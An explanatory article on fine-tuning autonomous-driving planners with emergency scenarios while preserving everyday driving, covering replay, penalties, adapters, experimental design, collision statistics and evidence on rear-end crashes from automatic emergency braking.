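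In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two trained planners on seven groups of ordinary recorded scenes, one group after another, as a company might when new data arrives. They compared four training methods and measured how well each final version drove in closed-loop simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Diffusion Planner | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.823 | 0.528 |
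| All parameters | 0.538 | 0.258 |
| Adapters only | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| Adapters with replayed scenes | 0.828 | 0.454 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.832 | 0.406 |

Most of the adapter-only loss for Diffusion Planner came from one group, labelled "stationary". The planner collapsed when the researchers trained on that group last, but if another group followed, training on it largely undid the damage. Two runs in the original order, differing only in their seed, scored 0.318 and 0.364, while reversing the order gave a final score of 0.776. So if a team adds emergencies last and releases the car straight away, there is no later training to repair any damage.

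The study also shows that a team can miss the damage even if it checks ordinary scenes. In all 12 PlanTF runs, the planner drove worse than the starting model when its own actions affected what happened next. Yet in 6 of those runs, its planned paths in recorded scenes ended up closer on average to those of the human drivers. Checking against recordings revealed the worst collapses, but it also passed some versions that drove worse than the starting model.

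### Replaying ordinary driving

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored ordinary scenes into the new training. In the one-parameter example, if 80 per cent of the training scenes are everyday ones, *w* settles at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0

instead of drifting towards 6. That is still a compromise, because this car has no way to tell the two situations apart. A real planner that sees both kinds of scene can learn to respond to them differently.

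Replay can work with few stored scenes and little extra computation. Li and colleagues stored 512 scenes from each completed group, which together made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, and gave them a quarter of the weight of new scenes. The planner processed 19 per cent more scenes as a result. Replay raised Diffusion Planner's final score from 0.318 to 0.828 in the run that ended with the damaging group.

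Replay protects only the driving skills that the stored scenes cover. The researchers kept no data from the planners' original training, and they left high-speed driving out of the updates so that they could test it separately. Even with replay, Diffusion Planner's average path error in high-speed scenes rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, although a technical change at the start of training may account for part of this. A company that replays only city driving while it trains on emergencies could similarly make its cars worse at motorway driving.

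No method in the main experiment, including replay, measurably improved on the starting model. On a larger set of 630 test scenes, the replay version of Diffusion Planner scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 for the starting model.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used replay in a setting closer to emergency training. In their simulator, an expert program took over when a collision was less than a second away, when the car failed to slow behind another vehicle, or when it got stuck in dense traffic. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of 20 per cent takeover samples and 80 per cent original data. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model's driving score on Bench2Drive was 89.7, which was 4.9 points higher than a strong earlier model's, and its average time to collision was 12 per cent longer. It is sensible to include the cases where the car was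 stuck, because the model learns from them when to go as well as when to stop. But Bench2Drive consists of difficult routes, so the result does not show that everyday driving was unharmed.

### Alternating normal and hard scenes

Developers who train a model by trial and error can alternate between normal and hard scenes throughout. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated town with 20 other vehicles. In the hard scenes, a language model edited a nearby vehicle's path so that it braked suddenly, cut in or made another dangerous move. Their main version had one hard scene for every two normal ones.

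In normal traffic across three towns, this car crashed in 21 per cent of drives, compared with 29 per cent for a car trained with the adversarial method CAT and 25 per cent for one trained by another method without such attacks. It was about 5 per cent slower than the car trained without attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that alternation prevents forgetting. Their experiment can't establish that, because they did not train a car on hard scenes alone and the three methods differ in other ways. The cars also apparently learned from scratch, so they had no earlier skill to lose.

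The comparison of different ratios isolates the mix better. The figures are averages over three seeds, with the spread after each.

| Normal scenes per hard scene | Crashes in hard scenes (%) | Crashes in normal scenes (%) | Route completion in normal scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 ± 10 | 27 ± 15 | 91 ± 8 |
| 4 | 27 ± 6 | 20 ± 10 | 94 ± 5 |
| 8 | 30 ± 10 | 23 ± 15 | 92 ± 5 |
| 16 | 30 ± 10 | 17 ± 6 | 91 ± 7 |

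The car trained on the largest share of hard scenes handled them worst. Perhaps it had too little normal practice to learn basic control, which it also needs in an emergency. The researchers prefer eight normal scenes per hard one, but the results for ratios of four, eight and sixteen are too close to tell apart. In normal scenes, even the difference between ratios of two and sixteen is within the spread of the results.

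### Penalising change

A team that cannot keep the old data can penalise changes to the model instead. One method estimates how much each parameter matters to the old skills and adds a penalty for moving the important ones. In the one-parameter example, suppose the training error becomes

(*w* − 6)² + 4 × (*w* − 1)²

This is smallest at *w* = 2, as with 80 per cent replay, because the penalty happens to have the same shape as the everyday error. In a real planner, the penalty only approximates that error, and the approximation gets worse as the parameters move further from their old values.

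Liu and colleagues compared R2SE with EWC, a parameter penalty of this kind. EWC raised PDMS from 87.0 to 88.6 and limited forgetting well, but it left more hard cases unsolved than any other method they tested, and it needed much more computing. Strong penalties generally make hard cases difficult to fix because the parameters that matter for ordinary braking are often the same ones that must change for emergency braking.

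Gradient projection, which did well in Li and colleagues' tests, modifies each training step instead. It removes the part of the step that would alter the model's response to patterns it relied on in earlier scenes. Every protected pattern reduces what later training can change, so this method can also leave too little capacity for new skills.

Other teams penalise changes in behaviour and leave the parameters free to move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each action *a*:

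sum over actions of *P*old(*a*) × ln(*P*old(*a*) / *P*new(*a*))

Suppose the old model keeps its speed with a probability of 0.9 and brakes with a probability of 0.1. If the new model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If they are 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.37, or ten times as much. The penalty is therefore small for small adjustments, and a large adjustment must raise the score a lot to outweigh it.

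In *MindDrive*, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 49.3 per cent to 55.1 per cent with this penalty, but lowered it to 46.7 per cent without it. The penalty can also be too strong. *MAGNIFIED* (2026), another study of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, found the fewest collisions and road departures with a moderate penalty, and worse results with a stronger penalty or none.

The choice of situations in which the penalty is calculated matters as much as its strength. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares the two models only in situations that the car meets during practice, not across the recorded human data. This is reasonable when practice covers all kinds of traffic. But if a car practises only emergencies, the penalty keeps its emergency behaviour, which the team wants to change, close to the old model's and places no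 direct limit on how it drives down a quiet street. The team should also calculate the penalty on ordinary scenes, which again requires storing some.

### Adapters

Adapters add a skill by training a small set of new parameters while the original model stays frozen. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving challenge, froze 48.3 million planner parameters and trained adapters with 0.54 million, adding a penalty for departing from the original behaviour. If the new skill turns out badly, the team can remove the adapters and restore the original planner exactly.

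Freezing the original parameters doesn't preserve the old behaviour while the adapters are active, because the adapters change the model's output in every scene, including ordinary ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, training Diffusion Planner on the damaging group of scenes harmed its performance on the other groups about twice as much with adapters as with full fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues also found that adapters gave hardly any protection. Their three-billion-parameter model retained 64.6 per cent of its score with ordinary adapters and 64.3 per cent with full fine-tuning.

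Adapters worked better in that study when the model used different ones for different scenes. Mao and colleagues trained several sets, added a small network that chose and blended them according to the scene and the question, and gave the model extra learned prompts. The model then answered traffic questions better than the fully fine-tuned version, but it still lost 21 per cent of its score on rare objects.

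### Switching between ordinary and emergency driving

A car's ordinary driving can stay exactly as it was if the car uses its new skills only when it needs them. This requires a way to switch between the original model and the new skills, and R2SE provides one. It trains six sets of adapters, each of which produces its own plan. The variance between the plans measures how uncertain the new skills are in the current scene. R2SE compares this with the uncertainty it recorded on the hard training cases, and returns to the original model when the scene seems too unlike those cases for the adapters to be reliable.

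Adding the switch raised PDMS from 89.7 to 91.6. At the best setting, the car returned to the original model in about half of the test scenes. PDMS was 90.1 when it did so in only 2 per cent of scenes, and 90.3 when it did so in 83 per cent. The rule for judging uncertainty mattered more than how often the car switched back. With a simple percentile rule in place of the researchers' statistical model, PDMS fell to 87.9, which was worse than using the adapters all the time and less than a point above the original model.

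A team can also leave the everyday planner entirely unchanged and add a separate emergency controller that takes over when a crash seems close. The planner then can't lose any of its skills, but the team has to build, test and run two systems, and make sure that the handover between them doesn't jolt the car.

Suppose the controller takes over when the time to collision drops below a fixed limit. If a car at 50 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle and the limit is one second, the controller starts braking 13.9 metres away. At 6.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 14.8 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 13 km/h. A limit of two seconds leaves plenty of room to stop. But when a car brakes smoothly behind a queue at 2 metres per second squared and stops two metres short, its time to collision falls to 1.4 seconds, so a two-second limit would make the controller interrupt ordinary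 stops like this one.

A rule that took into account how hard the car would have to brake could avoid that mistake. But it would have to predict whether a drifting van was about to cut in, so the switch could still raise false alarms. If one scene in 10,000 is an emergency and the switch recognises nearly all of them, most of its activations will be false alarms once it reacts wrongly to more than about one in 10,000 ordinary scenes.

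The harm from a wrong activation depends on what the car does next. R2SE's adapters were better than the original planner on the test scenes overall, even without the switch, so using them by mistake would often do little harm. A controller that can only brake hard could cause a rear-end collision each time it activates wrongly in traffic. A team can limit the harm by having the controller brake gently at first and harder only as evidence of an emergency grows, but in a real emergency the gentle start uses up some of the distance the car needs to stop.

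## Running the comparison, and why its result is hard to predict

Even after a team has chosen its emergency scenes, their share of the training and a way to protect old skills, it can't predict how the retrained car will drive without testing it. Studies of the adversarial method CAT disagree even about the direction of its side effects. Nie and colleagues and Mei and colleagues got opposite results for route completion. Results for road departures also conflict. Stoler and colleagues found that CAT increased them. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye and colleagues found a small decrease, from 2.8 per cent of drives for cars trained on recorded traffic to 2.0 per cent for cars trained with CAT. But when they tested the same cars on recordings from another dataset, nuScenes, CAT raised the figure from 9.4 to 10.6 per cent. Chance could explain some of these differences.

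### What theory can and cannot predict

Each step of emergency training moves the model's parameters in the direction that most improves it on emergencies. For a small step, the effect on everyday driving is roughly

change in everyday error ≈ −η × (*g* · *h*)

Here η is the size of the step, and *g* and *h* are the directions that would most improve everyday driving and emergency driving, respectively. The product *g* · *h* multiplies the two directions parameter by parameter and adds up the results.

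Suppose a model has only two parameters, following distance and sharpness of steering. Everyday driving would improve most if the first went up by 2 and the second went down by 1. Training on emergencies that require braking raises the parameters by 3 and 1. The dot product of the two sets of changes is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, which is positive, so everyday error falls. Training on emergencies that require swerving raises them by 1 and 4. The dot product is then 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which is negative, so everyday error rises. The same number of emergencies can thus improve or worsen everyday driving, depending on how far the skills overlap.

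Once a car drives as well as it can on its everyday training scenes, *g* is close to zero. A small step then has almost no effect on the everyday error, and a large step in any direction raises it. This is one reason to expect emergency training to help a car that drives poorly more than one that already drives well. But the formula describes error only on the training scenes, and emergency training might still help a well-trained car in everyday scenes it hasn't seen.

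The result also depends on the model's capacity. A small model may have to compromise between everyday and emergency responses that a large one can keep separate, but you can't tell from the number of parameters whether training has found the better solution. The training score also affects the result, as with the car that learned to wait behind every van.

Nor does the effect have to grow steadily with the dose. Imagine that emergency practice prevents some everyday collisions, with diminishing returns, and causes others in proportion to the square of the emergency share, because large changes to the parameters cost far more than small ones. If *s* is the share in per cent, then with invented numbers

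change in collisions = −*b* × (1 − exp(−*s*/3)) + 0.3 × *s*²

where *b* is the most collisions that practice could prevent. The table compares a car with a lot to learn and a better one.

| Emergency share | Change in collisions, *b* = 40 | Change in collisions, *b* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −11 | −5 |
| 5% | −25 | −9 |
| 10% | −9 | +11 |
| 20% | +80 | +100 |

At 10 per cent, the emergencies make one car better and the other worse. A team that tested only 0 and 5 per cent would see a benefit in both cars and might make the bad mistake of expecting a larger one at 20 per cent. The team can use theory to suggest a curve of this shape, but it has to measure *b* and the other constants for its own car.

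### The same mix can help one car and harm another

Ye and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of what a training mix is worth:

*V*(*q*; θ) = *F*(*U*(θ, *q*))

θ stands for the car's current parameters, *q* for the mix, *U* for a fixed amount of training, and *F* for the score on a test afterwards. Under this definition, the value of a mix depends on the car that trains on it and on the test used afterwards.

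Their search ran for 12 rounds with 10 candidates in each, and every candidate trained for 25,000 steps. After one round, they put three cars that had started from identical parameters into the same test scene. One accepted a narrow gap and crashed, another avoided the conflict but steered off the road, and the third slowed early and got through. The car that crashed had practised in the densest and fastest traffic, with minimum gaps of 2.7 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 3.9 seconds for the car that got through. The researchers acknowledge that such cases can't show which feature of the mix caused the difference. With one scene and one run per mix, chance could also have contributed.

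They then condensed the best mixes into a fixed schedule of six stages. The stages are, in order, dense traffic in which cars follow each other closely, smooth driving, fast and crowded interactions, sparse roads with awkward layouts, slow and well-spaced traffic, and calm traffic. The most hectic stage takes up a quarter of the training and comes before the halfway point. Ending on calm driving may help the car keep its everyday skills, since in earlier experiments the last group of scenes could do damage that no later training repaired.

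For the final comparison, the researchers trained five cars with each method for 300,000 steps and tested them on scenes not used in the search.

| Training | Success, Waymo (%) | Collisions, Waymo (%) | Success, nuScenes (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 79.6 ± 1.1 | 18.2 ± 1.1 | 65.5 ± 4.6 | 78.6 ± 1.6 |
| Easy to hard | 81.0 ± 2.9 | 15.2 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 79.8 ± 1.4 |
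| CAT | 81.6 ± 2.0 | 16.2 ± 1.9 | 66.5 ± 3.9 | 80.1 ± 1.9 |
| Six-stage schedule | 85.4 ± 2.3 | 13.2 ± 3.1 | 69.2 ± 2.9 | 82.7 ± 0.4 |

The single best car from the full search had a combined score of 84.0, higher than the schedule's average, but its lead came from a strong result on nuScenes. It succeeded in only 82.0 per cent of the Waymo scenes, and the schedule did better on those. Variety alone was not enough. A car trained on random mixes instead of the chosen ones scored 71.8, below the average for plain recorded traffic, although this was a single run.

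### The seesaw problem

When engineers repair a self-driving car's faults one at a time, they often run into what Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, calls the "seesaw problem" (University of Michigan Engineering, *Self-driving cars*, 2026). Engineers find a fault, simulate variations of it and train the car on them. Later, another side of the same fault or an entirely new fault appears.

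The training may have caused the new fault, as when CAT reduced collisions in Stoler and colleagues' tests but sent more cars off the road. The fault may also have been there all along. Suppose a car always crashes on entering a certain roundabout, but after retraining it enters safely and then crashes at the exit. The old version might also have crashed at the exit if it had got that far. Engineers can check by starting both versions inside the roundabout.

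Liu's remedy is to train on near misses as well as crashes. In simulated testing, near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes, and each one includes a successful escape. His team reports a 90 per cent improvement in a car's overall safety performance at Mcity, but a car could improve that much even if it also braked unnecessarily more often in ordinary traffic.

More practice with a hazard doesn't always teach a car to handle even that hazard. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated street where a parked truck hides a pedestrian who then steps out. A car trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method met this hazard repeatedly but was still hitting the pedestrian late in training. Its score rose at times while the collisions continued. Its time to collision fell during training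 and then only partly recovered.

A second car had help from an expert controller, which took over when a model of the near future predicted too much danger or uncertainty. The car later learned to imitate what the expert had done, and it improved much more steadily than the first. This may be because a crash penalty marks an action as bad without showing a better one, whereas the expert demonstrates when to brake. The experiment shows that the number of emergency scenes is a poor measure of what a car has learned from them, but it covers only one hazard and one standard method, so it doesn't show that exposure alone always fails.

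In a separate test on recorded Waymo scenes, averaged over five seeds, the expert-guided method also did better in normal traffic. Its cars collided in 8.8 per cent of unseen normal scenes, compared with 21.2 per cent for a common reinforcement-learning method, and were only 5 per cent slower. In adversarial scenes, the collision rates were 13.2 and 43.8 per cent. The methods differ in much more than their exposure to emergencies, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the mix.

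### How far small trials can predict the result

A designer might object that the problem is less chaotic than this suggests. Waymo found that failures fell smoothly as it used more computing power, and NVIDIA researchers used a few small pilot models to choose training data that clearly beat a random selection. Ye and colleagues found their schedule in a single search, but it worked in five new runs, and its results varied less between runs than those of any other method. Some planners' results also depend very little on chance. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that three training runs with different seeds differed by less than 0.02 points on the composite score PDMS, whereas an earlier model's scores had varied by about a point.

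These are good reasons to run small trials. A pilot can rule out shares that do obvious damage, show which everyday skills are most at risk, and give the team a first idea of how noisy its results will be. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language models, measures this noise by training the same configuration several times with different seeds or data orders. When that takes too much compute, it suggests measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of a single run.

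Pilot experiments are less reliable when the final car differs a lot from the pilot car. A small model has less capacity to keep emergency and everyday responses apart, so testing on one may overstate the harm. A briefly trained model has more left to learn, so testing on it may overstate the benefit. A team can't assume that these opposite errors cancel. NVIDIA's attempt to extrapolate from smaller experiments, for example, greatly underestimated how much driving data its model needed. Ye and colleagues tested the schedule with the same learning algorithm, simulator and source recordings that had produced it. Small trials can narrow the choice, but the team still has to test the version it plans to release.

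### An experiment a team could run

Suppose a team can train each version on a million scenes. It could compare emergency shares of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and take the emergencies from two sources, such as recorded near misses and adversarial scenarios. That gives nine versions, one without emergencies and eight with them. With five seeds each, the team would have to train 45 models. If only the adversarial versions drive worse, the way the scenes were made is more likely to be the cause than their number.

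Every version should start from the same model and get the same total amount of training. Otherwise, one may do better only because it had more practice. The team should also test each model at several points during training, because models learn faster from some mixes than from others, and a single early test could make faster learning look like a lasting advantage. Mei and colleagues' full method needed only 59 per cent as many steps as ordinary adversarial training to bring crashes in normal scenes below 16 per cent and route completion above 75 per cent.

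Equal training creates a problem of its own. If emergencies take up 20 per cent of a fixed total, everyday scenes fall from 100 per cent to 80. Should the car then drive worse in ordinary traffic, the team won't know whether the emergencies did harm or the car simply missed the everyday practice. An extra version can separate the two:

| Version | Everyday scenes | Emergency scenes | Collisions in the everyday test |
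|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 300 |
| With emergencies | 800,000 | 200,000 | 330 |
| Control | 800,000 | 0 | 325 or 302 |

The control trains only on the everyday scenes used in the version with emergencies. If it has 325 collisions, most of the increase comes from the lost everyday practice, and the team could fix this by adding the emergencies to the full everyday set. If it has 302, the emergencies account for nearly all of the increase, and the team should look at what the car learns from them. Because the control also trains for fewer steps, the team should run it again, repeating some everyday scenes until it reaches a million. If the cars from both runs drive equally well, the length of training is not the explanation.

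The test scenes, including their locations, must be new to every version. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained models on the usual division of the data and on a division that kept the locations apart, then tested both on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Models that used sensor data scored 3.4 to 6.1 PDMS points higher when trained on the usual division, apparently because they had memorised road layouts. Almost all of the gain came at places where a training drive had passed. In the experiment above, a version that trains on fewer everyday recordings may have visited fewer of the test locations, and could score worse even if its driving skill were the same. Keeping whole areas out of training avoids this.

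All versions should face the same test scenes, because changing the scenes can distort the comparison. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising driving styles, one random seed at first controlled both the training and the choice of test drives. One model's apparent gain was 1.16 in one run, 0.05 in another and 0.67 in a third. When the researchers fixed the test drives and repeated the training with the same seeds, the gains were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.17.

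The emergency test needs scenes from both training sources and from a third that no version has trained on, such as hand-built scenes. This mix shows whether a car has improved only against the kind of attacker it practised with. Before the first run, the team writes down a non-inferiority margin for each everyday measure, meaning the largest decline it will accept. It might accept up to 10 per cent more collisions and a loss of up to one percentage point in route progress.

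### How to read the collision counts

Say the version without emergencies has 300 collisions in 20,000 everyday scenes and a version with emergencies has 330. If each car had driven through its own random sample of scenes, the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, would be

√(300 × 0.985 + 330 × 0.9835) ≈ 24.9

The difference of 30 is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 fewer collisions to 79 more.

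This result does not show that training on emergencies did no harm. With a margin of 10 per cent, or 30 collisions, the interval includes both no change and an increase of more than twice the margin. To show that the new version is acceptable, the team needs the whole interval to lie below 30. If training on emergencies had no effect, the team would need about 100,000 scenes per version for an 80 per cent chance of getting such an interval.

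The calculation also assumes scenes are independent, but scenes cut from one drive share the same weather, roads and traffic, so failures tend to cluster. Suppose the 20,000 scenes come from 1,000 drives of 20 scenes each, and collisions within a drive have a correlation of 0.05. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the gap shrinks to about 0.9 standard errors. To account for this, Poh and colleagues resample whole drives at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference 2,000 times, each time with a new sample. The middle 95 per cent of these differences gives the confidence interval.

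Using the same scenes for both cars improves the comparison. Imagine that both cars collide in 240 of the scenes, the original alone in 60 and the retrained car alone in 90. The 240 shared collisions cancel out. The standard error comes only from the scenes where the cars differ:

√(60 + 90) ≈ 12.2

Now the same difference of 30 is about 2.4 standard errors, and the interval runs from 6 to 54 more collisions (again ignoring clusters). The gain in precision depends on how often the cars fail in the same places, so the team should report all three counts.

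This is good evidence that one trained model is worse than another, but much weaker evidence about the training mix, because each mix has produced only one model. If the team retrained on the original mix with a new seed, the results of the two models from that mix might also differ in 150 scenes. The 90 new failures would then be no more than the usual variation between runs, even if they looked like a trade-off.

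Here are invented results for five seeds of each mix, starting with the pair above:

| Training mix | Collisions in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No emergencies | 300, 322, 281, 309, 288 | 300 |
| With emergencies | 330, 311, 318, 296, 345 | 320 |

The average difference is 20 more collisions, and the interval based on the spread between runs is from 6 fewer to 46 more. The evidence for harm is weaker than it seemed from one pair, but the team still can't claim that the difference is within its margin of 30. Ten seeds with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 16 either side of the average. Testing the same ten cars on more scenes would not remove the differences that arose in training.

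Those differences can be larger than the error bars researchers usually quote. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studied language models, puts the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at about 3.4 percentage points. Retraining with the same recipe but new random seeds produced variation roughly twice as large.

Simulators with random traffic add noise of their own, since the same car can get a different result on a second attempt. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured this for models that learned simple grid-world tasks by trial and error. Noise in the testing explained 16 per cent of the variation between training runs with different random seeds for one type of model and 37 per cent for another. The rest came from real differences between the trained models. Pass-or-fail verdicts were less reliable, and retesting the same saved models changed the verdict on whether a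 model had learned the task for 8 of 30 runs. A team should therefore test each trained model several times before deciding whether a car meets its margin.

Results from real planners can stay ambiguous even when researchers do most of this. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new planner with matched controls on the same 220 Bench2Drive routes, in three pairs of runs with matching seeds. The new planner won every time, beating one control by an average of 0.60 points, but its own score varied by 0.65 between seeds. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three pairs.

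The risk of a false conclusion grows with the number of versions compared. If a team compares eight versions with the original and none of them differs from it, there is still roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will look different at the usual 5 per cent level. The version with the best score will also tend to have been lucky. Ye and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their mixes on one set of scenes and reporting results on another. A team can do the same, and reserve a final set of everyday scenes for testing the one or two versions it might release.

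### Estimating crash rates in ordinary traffic

A good self-driving car crashes so rarely that 20,000 ordinary scenes may contain no collisions. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a probability *p* to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(*p* × ε²) simulated drives. If a car crashes once in ten million drives, estimating that rate to within 10 per cent takes about a billion drives.

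Rare-event simulation reduces this number by making danger common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. Each crash gets the weight

probability of the drive in ordinary traffic ÷ probability of the drive in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one ordinary drive in 100,000, and the test includes it in one drive in ten. In 10,000 simulated drives, the car meets 1,000 cut-ins and crashes in 50 of them. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.0001, so together they count as 0.005 of a crash in 10,000 drives, or five crashes in ten million drives. Without the weights, the estimate would be one crash in every 200 drives.

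Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to do this. The drivers mostly behave normally, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a known probability. On a two-lane highway, 234 million ordinary test drives of 400 metres produced about 37 crashes, a rate of 1.58 per ten million drives. The adversarial test produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million drives. After weighting, each of these counted on average as about one 20,000th of a crash, and the two estimated crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30 per cent took an average of 91,000 adversarial drives, compared with 190 million ordinary ones. The weighted results also matched ordinary traffic on types of crash, impact speeds and near misses, so a team could use the method to estimate minor accidents separately.

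The savings vary widely. O'Kelly and colleagues used a different method to find dangerous traffic and got 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. Liu and Feng warn that such methods can become very inefficient in complicated scenes, because a few drives get enormous weights.

A test can also miss some crashes altogether. When Feng and colleagues trained their simulated drivers with a more conventional method, the drivers caused more and more crashes, yet the weighted crash rate came out too low. This can happen if a test concentrates on some kinds of crash and hardly ever generates others. The risk is particularly high after emergency training, because the training may have changed how the car fails. For example, simulated drivers that mostly cut in front of the car will seldom reveal that the new version brakes for plastic bags.

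One safeguard is to draw half the test drives from ordinary traffic. No drive can then have a weight above 2, because the test generates every ordinary situation at least half as often as it occurs on the road. The team doesn't need rare-event methods for faults that occur once in a few hundred drives, such as needless braking, and can simulate a lot of ordinary traffic instead.

Running more simulations can't correct a wrong model of that traffic. If dangerous cut-ins really happen once in 20,000 drives instead of once in 100,000, the estimate in the example above is a fifth of what it should be, and simulating more drives only makes the wrong estimate more precise. O'Kelly and colleagues stress that their probabilities are meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is right. They trained theirs on videos of real highway traffic, and the standard errors they report don't account for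 mistakes in that model. Liu and Feng likewise warn that an inaccurate simulator can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is and mislead its developers.

Tests with a real car remove only part of the problem. University of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* describes trials in which a real car drove on a track among virtual vehicles, so its brakes and steering were real but the drivers around it were still simulated.

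Such errors often don't cancel out when a team compares two versions in the same simulator. Suppose a car and the vehicle behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the car brakes to a stop for no reason. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after half a second, they need a gap of about 7 metres to avoid a collision. If they take a second and a half to react, they need about 21 metres. A simulator whose drivers always react within half a second will therefore show no collision in either version, however often the retrained car brakes. This error favours the version that brakes needlessly, so the team should check the simulated drivers' reaction times against recordings of real drivers before it trusts a count of rear-end collisions.

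## Checking for minor accidents on real roads

The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how hard the car in front brakes, as well as on how quickly the driver behind reacts. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by less than 4 metres if the car in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared, but by more than 19 metres if it brakes at 7. Many drivers leave a smaller gap than that in town.

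Emergency training could therefore lower or raise this risk, depending on whether the car learns to slow down early and gently or to brake hard at false alarms.

### Evidence from automatic emergency braking

The best measurements of this effect come from cars with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash ahead. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, analyzed police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. For most makes, she compared cars with the optional safety system to the same models without it. Two Volvo models had low-speed braking as standard, so she compared them with similar luxury cars from other makers.

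| System | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Hitting the vehicle ahead, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning plus braking at higher speeds | −50% | −56% | +20% |

Speed and timing may explain part of the pattern. A driver who gets a warning can brake earlier and more gently. The low-speed system worked only up to 19 mph (about 30 km/h). At that speed, the gap in the example above would shrink by about 10 metres instead of 19. A system that brakes hard at higher speeds gives the driver behind less room. But the study did not test this explanation, and the groups of cars differed in other ways. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), most of the cars also had adaptive cruise control,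 which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The institute thought this might account for some of the benefit. Adaptive cruise control could also have affected how often other drivers hit these cars from behind.

That first account of the study left out crashes in which a car was only hit from behind, because nobody would expect the system to prevent them. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to measure the benefit, but it would have hidden the side effect.

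The system still did more good than harm. If a group of cars without it hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and were hit from behind 100 times, warning and braking would change those figures to 50 and 120, reducing the total from 200 to 170. If every car had such a system, the cars behind would brake automatically too. Cicchino estimated that this would have prevented almost a million police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States in 2014.

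Later studies confirm the benefit. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes an analysis of 98 million vehicles by a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports that rear-end crashes fell by 46 per cent in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in models from 2021 to 2023. A newer analysis from MITRE found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. These figures don't measure how often the vehicles were hit from behind, so they don't show whether Cicchino's 20 per cent increase also applies to newer systems.

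Red-light cameras offer another comparison. They reduce dangerous side-on crashes, but they also lead more drivers to stop suddenly, which increases rear-end crashes, though these are usually less severe (IIHS, *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*, 2025). Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, used crash data from 19 states to study how automatic braking changes this trade-off. IIHS concluded that automatic braking will reduce the increase in rear-end crashes as more cars have it. A needless stop by a self-driving car may therefore do less harm in ten years than it does now. Motorcyclists will benefit less, because hardly any motorcycles have automatic braking.

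The evidence from automatic braking is only an analogy for a designer choosing a training mix. Automatic braking acts for a moment, and a human does the rest of the driving. The training mix affects a model that drives all the time, so it can also change how closely the car follows others, where it sits in its lane and how long it waits at junctions. Cicchino's study suggests that hard braking can cause rear-end crashes, but a designer can't use it to estimate how often a particular mix will make the car brake hard.

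### Investigations of needless hard braking

Several recent US investigations concern vehicles that braked hard without good reason. NHTSA found in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by robotaxis from Amazon's Zoox had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. One was not covered by the federal reporting rules, so a count of reported crashes would have missed it. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles and acknowledged that it "may have reacted over-cautiously". One of the two software faults involved a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk, according to Claims Journal (2025).

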